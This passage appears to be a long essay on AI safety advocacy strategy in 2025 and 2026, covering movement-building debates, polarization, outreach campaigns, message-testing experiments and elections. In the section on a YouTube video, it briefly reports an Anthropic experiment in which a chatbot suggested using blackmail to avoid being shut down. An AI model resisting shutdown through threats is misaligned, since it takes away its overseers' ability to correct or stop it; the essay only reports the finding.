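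Leicht also thought that a movement could undermine existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, after populist Republicans such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn opposed it. Leicht believed the opposition worked because the senators took it for genuine public feeling. Five thousand activists matter to a politician mainly as a sign of what many more voters think. If a funder turns out to have recruited and placed them, they are a much weaker sign, and opponents can dismiss other people's sincere complaints as astroturf (fake grassroots support) too.

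This is a problem for Woods's advice to phone representatives, which works because hardly anyone calls. The more calls a campaign produces, the less a representative can learn from each one. Still, the callers would be real constituents who can vote, and opponents may accuse the community of astroturfing whatever it does. Johnston (2026) reported in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that in September 2026 a wave of Twitter accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a "bought-and-paid-for influence campaign". The accounts targeted former employees of AI companies as well as organisations, and Johnston found industry insiders and political groups spreading the accusation. Johnston also granted that many well-funded groups were trying to get their message to the public, which gives critics the kind of opening Leicht had warned about.

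Leicht wanted separate groups that speak for particular people, such as artists, workers or the young, instead of one broad movement. Leicht's model for these groups was Encode, a youth group that had made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Such groups are harder to capture, and if one embarrasses itself, the damage is less likely to spread to AI safety researchers.

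### Whether politicians would act without a public

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network on YouTube, replied furiously under the essay that the fate of his children was not for a small group in San Francisco to decide. He asked whether Leicht knew of any successful mass movement without the "mass" part. He said politicians would do nothing until ordinary people demanded action, and that getting people to demand it would take simplified messages. He added that people believe their neighbours far more than they believe experts.

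Leicht answered that anyone was welcome to get involved, but that he objected to building public involvement as a strategy. If people cared as much as Sherman said, he argued, nobody would need to build the movement. This argument also applies to Woods, who holds that most people already agree with her. But few movements could meet that standard. The campaign against the British slave trade had widespread support, and it was also deliberately organized, with a committee founded in 1787. Leicht's objection barely applies to the memes Woods posts as a private enthusiast, and applies more to her advice that donors should fund PauseAI.

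Staying quiet also damages credibility. Transformer described a survey from about 2024 in which 17 prominent AI safety experts named insularity and overly theoretical arguments among the field's biggest mistakes. One of them, Richard Ngo, said outsiders found it hard to know how far to trust a community whose stated motives so often led to the same results as seeking power. By 2026 Leicht himself spoke of "a huge epistemic gap" between people who think they are on the inside and everyone else, and said he had no solution. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First called this attitude "anti-politics" and argued that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the groups that show up will shape what it does.

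### Left and right

Leicht mostly feared capture and lost credibility. Polarization is a related danger. A movement that recruits through anger at corporations or worry about the environment may come to look left-wing, and conservatives may then oppose it for that reason. Activists who wanted a movement also feared this. In late 2025, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarized in America and that AI safety had to avoid the same outcome "at all costs". He wanted bipartisan messages and a coalition open to anyone who agreed with the group's proposed solutions, whatever their reasons.

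Cathy Rogers and Minh Nguyen disagreed about how broad a coalition on AI could be. Rogers, of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought climate campaigners had succeeded with many different tactics because they agreed on one goal, and that AI groups might find a common goal if they met regularly. Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expected an alliance with other opponents of AI to be overrun by passionate people who misunderstood the problem. He gave the example of the argument over how much water data centres use.

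They also disagreed about how far to go. Michael Trazzi thought a short PauseAI protest was too easy to ignore, so he went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, while other movements have used arrests to get attention. Rogers concluded from research that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, made home insulation a prominent issue even though the public disliked the blockades. More moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepted that radicals can help moderates in this way, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which is difficult when they share funders and a name.

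Sherman's career shows how quickly the association can become a problem. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, hired him as its director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, the split came after podcast clips appeared in which Sherman called burning down the AI labs the "proper reaction" to their race. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

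Some of the polarization may be avoidable. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* separates "load-bearing" politics, such as treaties and limits on computing power, from "hobby politics", such as a campaigner's opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Campaigners can't avoid the first kind, but the second makes them less credible to people who don't already agree. Woods's chicken comparison is close to hobby politics because it came with advice on how to treat animals, and someone who resents the advice may stop listening to her about AI.

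Other supporters of a movement thought polarization was already happening. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a longtime campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions, warns of "a lot of trouble" if AI becomes a contest between left and right, which it calls almost inevitable. Its author looks for arguments that would interest right-wingers but doesn't want to pretend to be one.

A later reply, *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, November 2026), questions whether partisan support does much harm. It argues that when an issue is popular, a politician who takes it up looks better and the issue looks no worse. President Trump retreated on tariffs under intensely partisan criticism because the tariffs were unpopular. When Senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing users said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him.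 On this view, campaigners should want the biggest audiences they can get, many of which are partisan.

These examples were picked to make a point, and climate change is a major counterexample. The argument also applies only to issues that are already popular and prominent. garrison thought this was true of AI safety by late 2026, or at least of strict regulation of AI companies. It was less true of extinction risk when Leicht was writing. In a 2025 Seismic poll cited by Transformer, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

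## Mass outreach put to the test, 2025 and 2026

When just_browsing and seed argued over Woods's memes in early 2025, neither had data on whether the memes helped. Over the next two years, campaigners paid to reach millions of strangers, and researchers ran experiments on what makes people worry about AI or do something about it. Other people ran these projects, so they are evidence about the approach Woods recommends, not about her own posts. Most of the numbers measure how much people watched, which doesn't show whether they believed a video, thought it mattered much, or did anything about it.

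### Getting people to watch

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, has made its own videos and paid for other people's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of Hank Green's popular science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

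Paying established creators works better than posting on a channel few people follow, because the creators already have audiences. It is less clear what the viewers concluded. Green said he took the warnings seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video did poorly at first. Spartz then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video got 10 million views. This fits Woods's belief in emotional language, at least as a way to get attention, though one video's success after a title change isn't a controlled test. People who read only the new title also learn the most alarming detail and miss the main finding.

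The closest thing to a large trial of Woods's style was a residency in Berkeley in July 2026, described in Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*. Nearly 60 creators lived there rent-free for a month, on condition that each posted a video of at least 15 seconds every day. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the most established organisations working on extinction risk from AI, paid part of the cost. The organisers told the creators they didn't have to mention AI, but hoped some would build large audiences, come to care about AI on their own, and be willing to help later.

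Most of the creators did not go viral. The most watched video on the programme's feed was a joke about a woman whose best friend finds out she has texted her ex-boyfriend. One video about AI, in which the science communicator Avisha NessAiver debunked false claims about how much water data centres use, got more than 6 million views and 800,000 likes. That is a large audience for such a dry subject, but the video's message was that a common complaint about AI was exaggerated, so it is hard to count as a success for a campaign against AI.

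One organiser, keltan, hoped to get more views per dollar than advertising would. The organisers had not yet done a full review when the month ended. The critics' worry about astroturf also came up, and one participant cheerfully agreed that the programme met the technical definition. CJ the X, a video essayist who advised MIRI, worried instead that without a moral argument that appeals to the left or the right, such videos would only reach people who already agreed.

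In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to estimate value for money in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They multiplied the minutes people spent watching a channel by scores for the importance of the audience, how well the videos conveyed their message, and how close that message was to the one the pair wanted to spread. Then they divided by the cost. Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 of these quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The pair estimated that a dollar of YouTube promotion buys about 8 ordinary minutes.

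Much of that advantage comes from the scores. Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos, had about 31.6 million minutes of viewing for about $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar, which is four times what promotion buys. The rest of his lead comes mainly from his audience's score of 12, where an average person scores 1. Three people had told Abramovitch that they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is a good reason to value his viewers highly if the aim is to find recruits. Woods wants to reach voters, and for that purpose an ordinary viewer should count about as much as a future researcher.

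Short videos ranked low, again largely because of a low score for their audience. One creator, whose short clips had been rated at 18 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, redid the calculation with different viewing figures and costs and got 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, which included weeks of unpaid work. Two well-informed people reached estimates that differed about twentyfold, so the estimates are little help in deciding whether to pay for memes.

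Minutes watched may also be the wrong measure. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, a reply to the estimate, objected to it because the aim is to get people to act. Martin Percy pointed out that YouTube's data covers watch time but not whether viewers understood anything or changed their minds.

### Changing minds

Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot experiment with 100 Americans. Twenty were friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Each person spent about three minutes on average reading one of four texts about AI risk, then answered two questions about how the text had affected them. Seventy-nine percent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21 percent who were much more concerned. About 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

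Wilson could compare the four texts with each other, but had no control group that read nothing or read about something else. No one recorded what the participants thought beforehand, either. A person who has just read a warning can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for, especially if the researcher is a friend. The 79 percent could therefore be much too high.

Wilson also reported effect sizes of 0.228 for concern and 0.176 for regulation, and concluded that the reading had a moderate effect. But this statistic, Cohen's f, measures how much the four groups differed, not how much readers' views changed. The differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern and 0.40 for regulation). A story about humans gradually losing control did best, and an explanation of how AI systems can take their goals too literally did worst. With only 25 readers per text, this ranking is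 little more than a reason to run a bigger experiment.

Woods had complained that AI risk offers nothing to photograph. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which stories with an identifiable victim raised people's concern about AI, apparently because they were more vivid. The most compelling story involved the victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. So a good story can partly make up for the lack of photographs, though it is harder to see how to do this for extinction, where everyone is a victim. The experiment also did not test humour, so it doesn't show whether a joke or a meme would have worked as well.

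The strongest evidence on belief comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi at the University of Zurich, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about the harm AI does now. This is fairly good evidence against the claim, often made by critics, that talk of extinction distracts from present problems. But people still ranked present harms such as bias and misinformation above the existential threat, as Neuroscience News reported, so a message can change what people believe without much changing their priorities.

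### From worry to action

Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, wanted to know why many people worry about AI but few act on it. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, called this a "mobilization gap". The researchers planned to show people different possible harms, then measure what they said they would do and what they actually did, such as signing a petition.

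Researchers ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards. A technology founder summarised the results in a 2026 essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. After participants had read about the harms, the researchers scored each harm by how willing it made participants to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

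The score of 14 is a position on an index, not the percentage of people willing to act, and the essay doesn't explain how Social Change Lab calculated it. Suppose each score is a message's effect as a percentage of the biggest effect. If reading about the environment raised the share of people willing to act by 7 percentage points, reading about extinction raised it by about 1. If the environment message raised it by 35 points, the extinction message raised it by about 5. The scores would be the same in both cases, but a campaigner might be quite happy with a 5-point effect and would probably give up on a message with a 1-point effect.

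Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. A signature is better evidence than a promise, but the figure combines all participants, so it can't show whether those who read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act on a harm that was already happening or that threatened others, especially people they felt responsible for. The finding about anger counts against Woods's favourite comparison, because people are unlikely to get angry at a superintelligence for being as indifferent to humans as humans are to chickens. Her story about a Meta system that farms people for clicks might work better because it includes a company they can be angry at. However, the link between anger and action is only a correlation, and the people who got angry may already have been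 the most inclined to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that those about extinction were the weakest in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers suggested that people push away thoughts of their own death and find it hard to imagine change that keeps accelerating. They also thought a story in which everyone dies leaves the listener with nothing to do, because there is nobody to rescue.

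The founder saw the same pattern outside the experiments. PauseAI's biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a data centre, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is not quite fair to PauseAI, because signing a petition is much less work than going to a march and residents fight unwelcome construction of every kind. Still, more than 800 local groups in 49 American states were organising against data centres by then, and there was no comparable organising against the risk of extinction from AI.

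The extinction message has worked on one audience, parliamentarians. The essay credits a three-person ControlAI team with using it to persuade more than a hundred of them, from several parties, to publicly back AI safety measures. If that is typical, the message may work better in private meetings with politicians than with the public, roughly the opposite of what Woods would expect.

### Starting with jobs

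Results like these have led some campaigners to propose starting with everyday concerns, such as jobs, children and electricity bills, and bringing up extinction later or not at all. John Sherman told Transformer that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of Humans First said the everyday complaints were symptoms of an underlying disease, in which billionaires gather enormous power with nobody to restrain them.

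The founder's essay cites two precedents. After the death of Molly Russell, a British girl to whom Instagram had shown harmful content, campaigners used her case to help win the Online Safety Act, which the government has kept extending, including to AI chatbots. A fight over data privacy in California produced a law that some twenty states have copied. The founder argues that the rules people want for companion chatbots or hiring software, such as testing and incident reporting, could later apply to the most advanced systems too, but admits that this overlap is the least proven part of the argument.

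It is also the part that matters most to someone who wants a pause. Both precedents grew within their own subject, but going from chatbot safety to a limit on computing power would be a much bigger jump. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) suggests that people don't have to fear extinction to want fairly strict rules. Americans supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on chips. A pause was not among the six, though, and it is harder to justify to someone whose only complaint is about jobs.

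People who join with one worry about AI also don't necessarily come to share the other. A PauseAI Australia organiser guessed that about half of those who joined were much less interested in extinction than in their other grievances about AI. Another person, who had spent about a year at PauseAI, once expected supporters to start caring about extinction, just as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals, but now thinks that counting on this is a bad strategy.

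The proposal could also make the cause look left-wing. A reader of Transformer warned that campaigns of this kind could turn AI safety into one more part of a "lefty-activist omnicause", which would be useless for influencing a right-wing administration. The reader suggested still talking about jobs, but in a way that appeals to populist conservatives, who might be horrified by a future in which everyone lives on government payments and nobody can improve their situation through hard work. This seems right as far as it goes, because worry about jobs isn't obviously partisan until it is tied to taxing billionaires to pay for the consequences.

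### Parties and elections

In early 2026, American voters showed little sign of a partisan split over government control of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and about two-thirds said the government had done too little to control AI. According to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed at roughly equal rates, while the gap between the parties on other issues is often 65 to 76 points. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a poll with a similar result, though a coalition of artists who want AI companies to respect copyright had paid for it.

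Officials were already less united than voters, who could still become divided if they follow their leaders. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that money from both camps had polarised the field, and that policymakers now either embraced AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resisted it.

British voters show another way a shared worry can become partisan. *UK AI Compass*, a 2026 study, found that the voters leaving the Labour Party were the most worried about AI. Those who had given up on the political system tended to move to Reform, on the right, while those who still thought somebody could fix it went to the Greens. A campaign that makes people angrier about AI may therefore help both parties, even though they agree on very little.

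*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written before the American midterms of November 2026, predicted that they would be the first large test of whether public pressure over AI could sway votes. Opposition to data centres was already becoming an election issue. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado, a first-time candidate endorsed by Senator Bernie Sanders, ran for local office opposing a $165 billion data centre and won her primary in June. The industry was also preparing for the elections. Transformer reported in April that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI campaign groups, claimed to have raised $140 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action.

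Maldonado's win is mildly encouraging for Woods, since voting takes more effort than answering a poll. But it was a single local primary, and Maldonado's voters may have had other reasons to choose her. Opponents of data centres mostly worry about water, noise and electricity bills, so her win is weak evidence of how a candidate who warned of extinction would do.

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", which was a new accusation against the campaigners. What a suspect read and wrote can't establish why he acted, and millions of people have seen similar warnings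 without attacking anyone, but the accusation damaged the campaigners whether or not it was true.

### Other reasons people worry

How much concern about AI has grown depends on the question asked, and outreach may have had little to do with any growth. IPPR, a British think tank, said in April 2026 that concern was "rising sharply". King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* reports a survey in which 52 percent of British adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 48 percent in October 2023. The founder's essay cites a Seismic Foundation figure that the share of people worried about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent over two years. If that figure is right, people became less worried about a risk that campaigners were warning them about.

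The campaigns were also small compared with the public. If every view of ControlAI's two collaborations and Spartz's hit video had come from a different American adult, they would have reached about one adult in twenty. The true share was lower, because many viewers were abroad and some watched more than once. An audience of that size could supply plenty of volunteers, but it could hardly explain why two-thirds of Americans want the government to do more.

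Job fears are a more likely cause, because even people who have never seen a video about AI safety have them. IPPR expected serious disruption to the labour market within a year, and also pointed to disputes over copyright and children's safety. News matters too. Participants in Social Change Lab's trial wrote much more about child safety during the peak week of the scandal over people using the chatbot Grok to make fake nude images.

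In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Coxon's warning was a blunt form of public outreach, so Woods could fairly claim it as support for speaking plainly. But it came from an insider who had given up a job to deliver it, and few people who post memes can show their sincerity that way. The warning also came months after the Annenberg survey, so it can't explain the agreement between the parties that spring.

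Researchers could separate these causes by running a campaign in some randomly chosen towns and not others, then comparing how many people in each place called their representatives. Without a test like this, the effects of events and outreach are hard to tell apart, partly because campaigners use the news. Avalon Warren, who took part in the Berkeley residency and has more than 1.3 million followers, had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion. That July she made a video about a security breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If one of her followers started worrying about AI that week, both the breach and the residency could have contributed.
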